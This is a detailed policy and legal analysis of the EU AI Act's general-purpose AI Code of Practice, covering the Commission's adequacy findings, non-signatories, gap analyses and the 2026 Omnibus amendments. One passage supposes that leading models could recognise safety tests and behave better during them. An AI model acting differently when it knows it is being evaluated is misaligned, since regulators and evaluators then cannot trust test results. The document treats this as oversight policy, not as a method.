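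CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, still considered the final Code a disproportionate burden on providers. But Brando Benifei, who had signed the March letter and joined the July protest, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code." He nonetheless welcomed the result as a compromise and a first level of protection.

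### The chairs' defence and their advice

The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety groups published a statement alongside the final text. They wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Most of the statement is about what the Commission still had to do to make the chapter work.

They had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies at the frontier, and they warned that hundreds of models could cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. Otherwise companies well behind the frontier would face requirements designed for the leaders, and the AI Office would have far more reports to read.

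The chairs also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the full team implementing the Act to 200. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as an example, because it had recruited from leading AI companies by paying well and hiring fast. They asked for a unit to follow developments at the frontier, since nobody at the Office had that job. Staffing affects how strict the Code is in practice, because where a company sets its own risk tiers, only someone who understands the model can tell whether the company's justification is sound.

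The chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, for instance every two years, with guidance from the AI Office between reviews. On that schedule, the first full review would come in mid-2027. They also wanted a way to make emergency changes that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The third draft had described these as a response to an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, but the chairs had not worked out who would issue them or how. Under that draft's preamble, an update would have applied only to companies that signed it, so a company could have declined an emergency change.

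## August 2025: The Commission finds the Code adequate

The Commission issued Opinion C(2025) 5361 on 1 August 2025, 22 days after it published the Code and one day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The AI Board reached the same conclusion in a separate assessment. Companies could now rely on the Code, and the Commission could not impose common rules unless it later judged the Code inadequate.

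### How the Commission matched the Code to the duties

The Commission compared the Code's 12 commitments with what the Act requires. The transparency chapter's single commitment covers the documentation that providers owe to the authorities and to companies building on their models. It comes with a Model Documentation Form, which the Commission counted among the Code's practical tools. The copyright chapter also has a single commitment, which covers the duty to have a copyright policy. A signatory could keep this commitment and still lose a copyright case because, as the Commission cautioned, signing the Code does not replace a company's other obligations under EU law.

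The ten safety commitments deal with Article 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission tied the Code's rules on incident reports and cybersecurity to the matching points of Article 55, among other links. It tied the documentation to Annex XI, the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain. On testing, the Commission pointed to adversarial tests and simulations, and noted that evaluations must be reproducible and must inform the company's decision on whether a risk is acceptable.

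The Code contains no commitment on the Article 53 duty to summarise training content. Article 56(2) lists the level of detail in that summary among the issues a code should cover, but the AI Office wrote its own template for the summary and kept it separate from the Code. A strict assessor could have called this a gap, though it made no practical difference because every provider must use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code. The Commission seems to have been satisfied with the duty being dealt with outside the Code.

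The Code's lack of performance indicators was more serious. The Commission acknowledged this but, as CADE recounts, considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being, especially those on systemic risk. The law allowed this because indicators are optional under Article 56(4), but their absence left the Commission without agreed figures for its later monitoring.

The Commission encouraged the drafters of later versions to explore performance metrics and expand reporting, according to BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025). The Commission did not make this a condition of its finding. A useful metric would have to measure results, such as how long skilled outsiders need to get past a model's safeguards.

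### The review cycle

The AI Office is to monitor how companies carry out the Code and coordinate updates at least every two years, as the chairs had suggested. Emerging risks, technological developments or experience of enforcement can justify an earlier update, so the Office can act sooner in an emergency.

A review in mid-2027 would have evidence from about a year of enforcement. It would have much less evidence about models released before August 2025, because their providers' extra time to comply will only just be ending.

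Signatories could still decline an emergency change. The companies it would cost the most are the most likely to decline, and their safeguards may be the ones that most need improving.

### The AI Board's separate assessment

The member states could have used the Board's assessment to disagree with the Commission, but they did not. The Commission presents its finding and the Board's as one conclusion, that the Code is "an adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance.

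The Board was not well placed to be a strong check. Its members had about three weeks in July to assess a long technical text. The Board had set up its steering group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and it had mostly advised or observed since then. The Board's agreement shows that no large group of governments was ready to block the Code, but it is probably weak evidence of the quality of the safeguards.

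### Coverage or strength

The test in Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the legal duties. The Commission's phrase, "adequately covers", looks like a standard formula, because it used the same phrase for a different code in 2026. The phrase therefore may not mean that the Commission also judged how well the Code covers those duties.

The Commission's reasons are better evidence. It credited the Code with clear objectives, consistency with the law, practical tools and sufficient reporting. These are reasons to think the Code addresses the duties and a company could follow it. They include no comparison with the best safeguards then in use, and no estimate of how much risk would remain if every signatory kept every commitment.

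Under the Code, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. By finding the Code adequate, the Commission therefore endorsed a procedure without setting any limit on the risk a company may accept.

Still, the coverage test had some substance. A code with no incident reporting or no security measures would have failed it, and a requirement that evaluations be reproducible does concern their quality. No company had yet worked under the finished Code, so the Commission had no reports to read and no record of whether the safeguards worked. On 1 August it could find, at most, that the text was good enough to start with.

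### The Commission's incentives

The Commission was assessing a text it had helped to produce. Its AI Office had organised the drafting and given the chairs legal advice. If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, it would have been admitting that its own process had failed.

If the Commission had rejected the Code, it would also have had nothing to replace it with. The duties were due to apply the next day, and every provider would have had to work out its own way of showing compliance. Common rules would have needed a draft and then a vote in a committee of member states. Verfassungsblog (2025) noted in July that companies were already pressing for a two-year pause in enforcement, and rejecting the Code would have given them a much better argument for one.

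By then the Commission had also spent three weeks promoting the Code. Before the assessment, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen urged providers to sign, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission had offered signatories a year of lenient treatment, which Verfassungsblog described as an effort to boost interest. Finding the Code inadequate in August would have been awkward, because companies had just agreed to follow it.

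The Commission did have reason to be demanding, because it would have to enforce the Act itself and a vague or unworkable Code would have made that harder. The AI Office worked with the chairs throughout, so it could object to a draft without waiting for the formal assessment. The Commission may therefore have found the Code adequate because the Office had already had problems fixed. If so, the substantive assessment took place in private during the drafting, leaving little to decide in the published one.

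### What the Opinion changed in law

Under the EU treaties, a Commission opinion has no binding force. The Opinion did not oblige anyone to follow the Code, and it does not bind the Court of Justice in any later dispute. Its practical effect came from the articles of the Act that let providers rely on a code to show compliance.

Even that effect was slightly uncertain at first. The Act refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code but does not specify whether a positive assessment counts as approval or whether approval requires an implementing act. The Commission settled the question for its own purposes in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a code counts as approved once the AI Office and the Board have assessed it as adequate.

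Latham & Watkins went further, telling clients in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* (2025) that the endorsement had given the Code "general validity". This is hard to reconcile with Article 56(6) as it stood at the time. The text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu required an implementing act for general validity, and the Commission never adopted one.

The Commission does not appear to have explained why it did not adopt a decision giving the Code general validity, but it had little need for one. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an analysis written before the Code's third draft came out, compares the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which the Commission can also give codes general validity. National authorities enforce the GDPR, so a decision that holds across the whole Union has some use. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose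 AI models, and the analysis concludes that the Commission's finding of adequacy would probably be enough.

The same analysis contains the best argument for using the power. In German labour law, the state can extend a collective agreement to a whole sector, so that employers outside it cannot undercut those who joined. On the strong reading, general validity would have worked the same way. But it would have made the Code compulsory just after the Commission had presented it to companies as voluntary, and some signatories might not have signed on those terms. The Commission no longer has this option, because the AI Omnibus removed the approval power in July 2026.

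As CADE points out, the Opinion leaves the Commission free to reassess the Code at any time. The Commission can also issue guidance or call for revisions without finding the Code inadequate. It accepted the lack of performance indicators before there were any company reports, and it could reasonably decide otherwise if the reports turn out to be too vague to compare.

### The 2026 labelling code

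The Commission and the Board have assessed one other code under this procedure. It concerns Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The article also requires deployers, the people and organisations that use such systems, to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The Commission issued a positive opinion on 8 July 2026 and the Board agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

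| | General-purpose AI code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts who led the drafting | 13 | 6 |
| Participants | More than 1,000 | More than 187 |
| Commitments | 12 | 8 |
| Published | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Commission's finding | Adequate, 1 August 2025 | Adequate, 8 July 2026 |
| Board's finding | Adequate, 1 August 2025 | Adequate, 9 July 2026 |
| Time from publication to the Commission's finding | 22 days | 28 days |
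| Time from the Commission's finding until the duties applied | 1 day | 25 days |
| Who enforces the duties | The Commission | Mainly national authorities |

The legal effect is much the same. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a statement that following the labelling code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the authorities can still investigate a company that has signed it.

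The labelling assessment did cover how well the measures work. Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the Board concluded that no single technique can currently meet all four requirements. The code therefore generally requires both a digitally signed record attached to the file and a watermark that people cannot perceive. Simpler rules apply to content that cannot carry the record, such as plain text.

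So an adequacy assessment can consider whether a safeguard is strong enough, at least where the law names the qualities it must have. Article 55 names no such qualities for the measures that reduce risk, which gives an assessor less basis for judging their strength.

The labelling code also distinguishes the measures companies need to comply with the law from those that are purely voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. A future version of the general-purpose code could do the same, which would make clear what the Commission thinks every provider must achieve, whether by following the Code or by other means.

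The incentives were similar in both cases. The AI Office again appointed the experts, and member states again had a part in the text they later assessed. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* page records that they contributed to the second draft through the Board. When the European Commission (2026) opened the labelling code for signature, it told companies what would happen "Once the Commission and AI Board approve the Code as adequate", wording that assumed approval. The result was the same even though there were 25 days to spare, compared with one in 2025. This is weak evidence that the deadline did not decide the first case.

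Two positive findings are weak evidence of how strict the Commission is. An assessor that rejected half of all codes at random would pass two in a row a quarter of the time. The two cases are also not independent, since the same office organised the drafting of both codes and could press for changes before publication. Even a strict assessor might therefore never publish a negative finding, because weak drafts would not reach the assessment. The Commission has not yet rejected a code, so nobody outside it knows how weak one would have to be to be rejected.

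## From August 2025: What providers outside the Code must show

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a company that stays outside the Code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets its duties. The Act does not define "adequate", list the evidence a company should supply or give the Commission a deadline. The published Act requires the Commission's assessment but not its approval, so a company can apparently release a model without waiting for the result.

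### What the Commission expects

The Commission gave some of the detail in its July 2025 guidelines and in a set of questions and answers. A provider outside the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis". In a gap analysis, the company would go through the Code and set out what it does in place of each measure. This is only an example, so a company could instead organise its evidence around the wording of Article 55, or point to technical standards it already follows. Under the guidelines, the AI Office may take such standards into account, including when it looks at cybersecurity and governance.

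Providers outside the Code can expect extra requests for information and access, possibly for as long as a model is in use. The Commission says the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply, so it typically needs more detail, including on each modification. A company that retrains its model every few weeks could find this expensive.

Signatories can also discuss the meaning of vague measures with the regulator. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it, according to the European Commission. Companies that have not signed may later have to compare their practices with an interpretation of the Code that they had no part in.

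Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, and the AI Office invites them to sign each updated version. How the Commission treats companies outside the Code therefore limits how strict the Code can become. If the Commission accepted much weaker evidence from Meta than from Google, Google would have a good reason not to sign the next version.

### Who has stayed out

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews (2025) had reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The Commission's page does not explain the difference.

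Meta is the best-known provider that has not signed the Code. Euronews reported that Meta objected that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta did sign the 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content, along with about 190 other organisations, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis of the choices facing Chinese developers in Europe.

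Meta's absence from the Code matters more now than in 2025. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, though it published no benchmarks. If Muse Wonder is as good as Meta says, it probably poses systemic risk in the Act's sense, and the open-source exemption would not apply even if Meta published the model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, suggests that Meta's obligations depend on whether it publishes the weights, but that would be true of a less capable model.

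Anything Meta has sent the AI Office about safety is confidential, but some of its evidence is public. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers an earlier model in the same family. Meta found that, without safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the "high risk" category of its own framework. It released the model after adding several layers of safeguards. Meta has promised that reports of this kind will include its risk assessments, test results, reasons for release and known limitations.

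This is close to what signatories put in a Model Report. Meta publishes it, whereas the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. Meta would therefore have plenty of material for a gap analysis of Muse Spark, but the analysis would still have to show whether outsiders tested the model as thoroughly as the Code asks and whether the Office gets the unredacted results.

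xAI has to use alternative means only for transparency and copyright. It signed the safety chapter but accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Its technical documentation is not public, but one of its answers on copyright is. The AI Office's mandatory template for training summaries asks whether the provider has signed the Code's commitments on respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. It then asks which opt-out protocols the provider honours. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company answers "No" to the first question. To the second it replies that it "respects opt-out signals", and gives the example of users of X, Musk's social network, who have opted out of training.

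That example would not help a newspaper or photographer whose website xAI's crawler visits. Under the copyright chapter, signatories should follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect. xAI may well follow it too, but it names no protocol in its public answer.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Muse Spark, Meta also answers "No" and refers readers to a web page about its crawlers. It gives the same link where the template calls for the most relevant domains it crawled. It reports the amount of audio in tokens, the small units into which models break data, although the template uses hours.

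No Chinese developer has signed the Code. The companies do not seem to have explained why, and the reasons in circulation come from outside observers. According to the Huxiu analysis, committing to European rules might prompt Beijing to restrict the export of model weights, while staying out means high compliance costs in Europe and no say in how the rules develop. The analysis is about the labelling code, which Chinese model developers also declined to sign, but its argument would apply here too. European companies meanwhile use Chinese models. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software.

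Some Chinese developers have published documents that let outsiders compare them with signatories. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has found 80 public training summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the method. These are some of the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* table:

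| Model | Provider | Position on the Code | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | Signed | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | Not on the list | B | C+ |
| Hy3 | Tencent | Not on the list | C+ | C |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Not on the list | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Signed | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Signed | C | D+ |
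| Muse Spark | Meta | Refused | C | D+ |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | Not on the list | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Not on the list | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Signed | D | F |

Signing the Code makes little visible difference to the grades. Meta gets the same grades as Anthropic, and a signatory gets the lowest. The lab also lists 46 models whose summaries it could not find, all from signatories. That probably reflects where the lab looked, since Alibaba and Moonshot, two of China's largest developers, appear nowhere on the page. The grades also have limited bearing on safety. The duty to publish a summary is the same for everyone and lies outside the Code, and a company that is vague about its data can still be careful about biological weapons.

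The Commission has not publicly accepted or rejected evidence from any provider outside the Code. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The two companies later named as having received safety questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories. So there is no public evidence yet that providers outside the Code face more scrutiny, though the Commission may be questioning them in private.

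### A provider with thin outside testing

Suppose a company that has not signed the Code trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold for systemic risk. Its staff test the model for six weeks on all four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. An outside firm spends five days testing the version that customers will get, on cyberattacks only. The company then releases the model in the EU.

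The company must already have notified the Commission that the model crossed the threshold. It publishes its training summary, which states that it has not signed the Code, and keeps technical documentation ready for the authorities. It also has to report its safety measures to the AI Office. In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers of systemic-risk models to do this without waiting for a request, whether or not they have signed the Code.

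If the company chooses a gap analysis, the part on outside testing might look like this:

| What the Code asks of signatories | What the company did | Its argument | A likely reply from the Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model before release | One firm tested for cyberattacks only | Article 55 does not specify who must test | It does require state-of-the-art methods, and leading companies may have made outside testing part of them |
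| Enough time, with 20 business days as an example | Five days outside, six weeks inside | The figure is only an example, and total testing took longer | Extra weeks inside do not help outsiders who ran out of time |
| Testers draw out the model's abilities as well as misusers could | Outsiders saw only the version with safeguards | Staff tested a version without them | Nobody independent knows what the model can do if the safeguards fail |
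| A company may go without outsiders if it searched early and found nobody qualified | No search | Qualified testers are scarce | A signatory would have had to look |
| A company that goes without treats the gap as added uncertainty | No change to its safety margin | Its own results were well within the margin | Those are the results that outsiders were meant to check |

The Office would compare the company's conduct with both the Code and Article 55, but only Article 55 is binding. Showing that the company did less than a signatory would have done under the Code would therefore not be enough to find a breach. The Office would have to show that the company's evaluation was not state of the art, or that the company had failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk.

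The company's legal argument is therefore serious, because the recital lets providers choose between internal and external testing. The Commission would struggle to establish a breach from the lack of external tests alone. But the company must still demonstrate that its means of compliance are adequate, and being allowed to test internally does not show that the testing was done well.

The company would do better to argue that it achieved the purpose of outside testing in another way. Outsiders have less reason to want the model to pass, and they bring skills that a company may lack. To address the first concern, the company could show that its testers report to the board and not to the product team, and that they fixed the pass mark before seeing any results. It could also give the Office raw outputs to check. A lack of skills is harder to address, because independent testers may still not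 know enough virology. If the company employs biosecurity specialists, it can describe their qualifications. Otherwise it has a real gap, and its best course is to reduce the related risk, perhaps by blocking detailed biology questions from everyone except vetted researchers until outsiders have tested the model.

A non-signatory could also rely on the Code's exception for models that are similarly safe or safer than an existing one. The Office has already accepted this exception for signatories, so it could hardly refuse a non-signatory that met the same conditions. However, few flagship models would qualify.

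The Office could ask more questions or test the model itself, which would supply some of the missing independence. The most likely result is probably a private compromise in which the company commissions outside tests for the risks where its own results came closest to danger, but does not match the Code elsewhere. Other companies would learn nothing from this compromise unless the Commission published it.

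### Whether the Code becomes a minimum for everyone

There is a good case that the Code is the benchmark in practice, even for providers that haven't signed it. An official deciding whether a non-signatory's measures are adequate has little else to compare them with. A company that submits a gap analysis against the Code has already accepted that comparison. Even a company that avoids the Code must state in its public training summary whether it signed the copyright commitments.

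The AI Office seems to think this way as well. Andreas Mätzler's law firm represents model providers in the EU and has handled the first requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That goes further than the Act, which requires providers outside the Code to comply with Articles 53 and 55 but not with the chapters. This is one lawyer's interpretation, and his firm sells compliance services, but few other people with direct knowledge of the requests have described them.

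The comparison is also becoming more detailed. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) through its publications office. It studies the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under that commitment, signatories assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to interpret these responsibilities, and it adds a checklist. The study is not binding, but a provider outside the Code with no one in charge of assurance would now find it harder to explain why.

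Fairness is another reason for the Commission not to let outsiders do much less than signatories. The signatories accepted costs that their competitors avoided, and would complain if it did.

Neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines bind providers outside the Code. A company could refuse to write a gap analysis without breaking the law, and no published decision has tested what "adequate" means. If the Commission rejected an outsider's evidence, the company could go to the Court of Justice, which would interpret the Act for itself. The company would argue that the Commission was making a voluntary document compulsory, and it might well win if the Commission had relied on the Code alone. The Commission would be much safer if it used the Code as evidence of what the industry can do and then explained which duty the company had breached.

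The Code is also a poor standard for comparison in places. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions that the companies partly set themselves and that are hard to compare. For example, companies decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a November 2026 open letter from three civil society groups, whose supporters include lawmakers and researchers, warns that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Without that capacity, the Office might accept a claim of equivalence from a provider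 outside the Code because it could not show otherwise.

The Code probably works better as a minimum for some measures than for others. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider outside the Code that took three weeks would struggle to show that it acted "without undue delay", as the Act requires, so the Code's deadline comes close to binding everyone. Security is similar, because the Code names attackers that every signatory must be able to resist, and an outside provider that could not keep out a capable criminal gang would find it hard to defend its security measures.

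Signatories set their own criteria for how much risk they accept, so the Office has no common limit to hold a non-signatory to. A company could copy the Code's whole procedure but set its danger tier very high, and its gap analysis would show no gap.

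## November 2025 to July 2026: The amended Act drops approval and keeps common rules

In November 2025, less than four months after finding the Code adequate, the Commission proposed giving up its power to approve a code and give it general validity. This was one of two powers in the 2024 version of Article 56 that let the Commission make detailed rules binding on model providers. The other let it adopt common rules if a code was missing or inadequate. Since 27 July 2026 the Act has contained only this second power, and a company could argue that it lapsed on 2 August 2025.

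The change was a small part of a large bill. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was mainly meant to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and reduce paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission estimated that the whole bill would save businesses, authorities and the public about €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

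The Commission gave only a general reason for ending approval, that the EU should impose harmonised conditions "only where strictly necessary". It treated approval of codes the same way as a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which it also wanted to drop. The template would have created work for companies, but the Commission had never used the approval power, so removing it could save little or no money.

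### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission's proposal contained a drafting mistake. Article 56(6) had two subparagraphs, one on monitoring and assessing codes and the other on approving them. The Commission wanted to end approval, but its amendment replaced only the first subparagraph. Read literally, the amendment would have left the approval power in place. By 12 February the presidency of the Council of the EU had corrected this in its *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which replaced the whole paragraph.

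Twenty-one member states commented on that draft, but the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records only one objection to the new Article 56(6). France expressed a "strong reservation" and asked to keep the 2024 wording, under which approval needed a vote by a committee of member states. France considered this the only procedure that gave governments effective control, and thought the AI Board offered less legal certainty and weaker oversight. Estonia unintentionally gave this view some support by describing the Board as part of the Commission's structure, although its members represent the member states.

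France wanted control over codes but did not ask for stricter ones. In the same reply, it proposed raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would have ended the presumption of high-impact capabilities for every model between the two figures.

Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client briefing with one sentence on codes of practice. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

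The negotiators changed Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, more than they changed Article 56(6):

| | Proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, February 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Article 56(6) replaced | First subparagraph | Whole paragraph | Whole paragraph |
| Who assesses a general-purpose AI code | The Commission, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion | Same | Same |
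| Who assesses a labelling code | The Commission | The Commission and the Board | The Commission, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
| Whether the labelling assessment is compulsory | No | No | Yes |
| Labelling duties that the assessment covers | Marking by providers | Marking by providers | Marking by providers and labelling by deployers |
| If the labelling code is inadequate | The Commission may adopt common rules | Same | Same |

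France therefore lost on both articles, although the final Article 50(7) gives the Board a formal role that the Commission had not proposed.

### Article 56(6) before and after

The old wording below comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu and the new wording from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | 2024 wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | "The AI Office and the Board shall assess" | "The Commission, taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board, shall assess" |
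| Test | Whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Same |
| Monitoring of objectives | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission and the Board, with a further duty on the Commission alone |
| Publication | "They shall publish their assessment" | "The Commission shall publish its assessment" |
| Approval | The Commission may approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union" | Deleted |
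| Vote by member states | Required for approval | None under this paragraph |

The amendment did not change the test, so it would not cause a code that passed in 2025 to fail now. The main change is that the Board, formerly a joint assessor, is now an adviser. In EU law, a duty to take "utmost account" of an opinion generally means that the decision-maker must consider it closely and may depart from it only for good reasons.

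The new wording also fits paragraph 9 better. That paragraph allows common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate after "its assessment under paragraph 6". Under the 2024 wording, the Office and the Board made that assessment together, so a company could have argued that the Office needed the Board's agreement to reject a code. Now the Commission makes the assessment, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, confirms that "AI Office" still means the Commission.

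The Commission has not yet used the new procedure. The Commission and the Board finished assessing the labelling code 18 days before the amendment took effect.

### Recital 41 and the "approved" code

The legislators explained the change in Recital 41 of the Omnibus. They kept the Commission's general point about necessity and added that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity, so it is "not strictly necessary" for the Commission to approve them by implementing act. This added reason was not in the February draft and may have been a reply to France, since governments have less need to control a document with little legal effect.

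The argument is partly circular, since one reason the Code had limited legal effect was that the Commission had never approved it. If "general validity" would have made an approved code the only accepted way to show compliance, approval would have had a large effect, and France had good reason to want a vote.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers that do not follow an "approved" code, even though the Omnibus removed the only procedure in Article 56 for approving one. On a literal reading, no code could now count as approved, and every signatory would have to prove compliance in the same way as Meta.

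Recital 41 is meant to prevent this. Under it, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). With this recital, the legislators endorsed the interpretation in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

But the recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2), and Article 54 is about the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2), which covers the systemic-risk duties. A court would probably treat the reference as a drafting error, because otherwise signatories could rely on the Code for their paperwork duties but not for their safety duties. Replacing "approved" in the articles themselves would still have been better.

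Whether a company can rely on a code now clearly depends on the Commission's assessment, so a company may worry that a later negative finding would stop it from relying on the Code.

### Whether the power to adopt common rules has lapsed

Suppose the Commission concludes in March 2027 that leading models can recognise safety tests and behave better during them, and that the Code's rules on evaluation no longer cover the duty in Article 55. It could publish a finding that the Code is inadequate. Whether it could then adopt common rules depends on one sentence in Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change.

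The English version, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, begins "If, by 2 August 2025, a code of practice cannot be finalised" and continues "or if the AI Office deems it is not adequate" following the assessment under paragraph 6. The dispute is over whether the date applies to both conditions or only the first.

A company that wanted to avoid common rules would argue that the date limits both conditions. The date comes before either condition, and the "it" in the second seems to be the code that was due by that date. The timetable also fits this reading, since codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply, which left time to assess them. The power could have been a temporary measure, meant only to give companies detailed rules to follow from the start. Recital 117 of the original Act also supports the company's argument, because its phrase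 "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable" is placed where it seems to apply to both conditions. On this reading, the power ended once 2 August 2025 had passed, because the Commission had found the Code adequate the day before.

The Commission would reply that the date limits only the first condition, because the sentence repeats the word "if" to start a new one. The first condition needs a date because drafters can nearly always finish a code if they have unlimited time, but a judgement that a code is inadequate doesn't need one.

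2 August 2025 also cannot be the date the whole power expired. The Commission could not be certain before that day that no code would be ready in time, and it would still have had to draft common rules and put them to a vote. So even under the first condition, it would have adopted the rules after that date. The only question is whether it also had to find a code inadequate by then.

The duty to monitor codes supports the same reading. Under paragraph 6, the Commission must "regularly" monitor whether a code achieves its objectives, and the duty has no end date. Paragraph 9 links common rules to the assessment under paragraph 6. It would be odd to require continuing checks but allow a binding response only to problems found in the first few weeks. This argument is good but not conclusive, because even without common rules, monitoring could lead to a revised code or to a finding that stops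 companies from relying on the old one.

Article 50(7) lets the Commission adopt common rules if it considers a labelling code inadequate, without setting a date. The company could argue that the legislators knew how to write a power without a date and chose not to in Article 56(9), even when they reopened Article 56 in 2026. But Article 50(7) has no condition about an unfinished code, so a date would have had nothing to limit. This supports the other side, because it suggests that the date in Article 56(9) was meant for the case of an unfinished code.

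The company's reading would also give the EU a lasting fallback for badly labelled images but none for a code on biological weapons and loss of control. It is hard to see why the legislators would have wanted that.

Recital 117 supports the company less than it first seems to. Read literally, it sets the deadline at the Act's general date of application, which Recital 40 of the Omnibus gives as 2 August 2026. That is a year later than the deadline in Article 56(9), the article Recital 117 explains. Recital 117 also still mentions the Commission's power to approve codes, which no longer exists. In any case, a recital cannot override the wording of an article.

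The English grammar alone cannot settle the question, because all 24 language versions of an EU law are equally authentic. Where they differ, the Court of Justice looks at the law's purpose and general scheme. That approach probably favours the Commission, since Article 56 as a whole treats codes as documents that the authorities keep under review.

The Omnibus left Article 56(9) unchanged, but this doesn't prove that the power to impose common rules survived, because the legislators may not have thought about the paragraph. They also left in its requirement to have codes ready by May 2025, which has no further use. Some evidence suggests that they kept the power deliberately. They were removing implementing powers they considered unnecessary, and a lapsed power would have been an obvious one to delete. They also kept the power to adopt common rules in Article 50(7), so they had no general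 objection to such rules. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government page, still lists common rules for general-purpose AI among the measures the Commission can adopt, but it also lists the approval of codes, so it seems to follow the 2024 text.

The Commission has the better argument, and the power has probably survived. But the company's reading is reasonable enough to use in court, and the legislators could have ruled it out by deleting a few words. A company that expects to win such a case has less reason to fear common rules, so the uncertainty weakens the power even if the Commission never tries to use it.

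### Effects on the industry floor

The Omnibus made it easier for the Commission to find a code inadequate. The Commission no longer has to share its assessment with the Board, and the Board could not block the finding if it disagreed. Member states would still vote later on any common rules, so the change would be of little use if the Commission expected to lose that vote.

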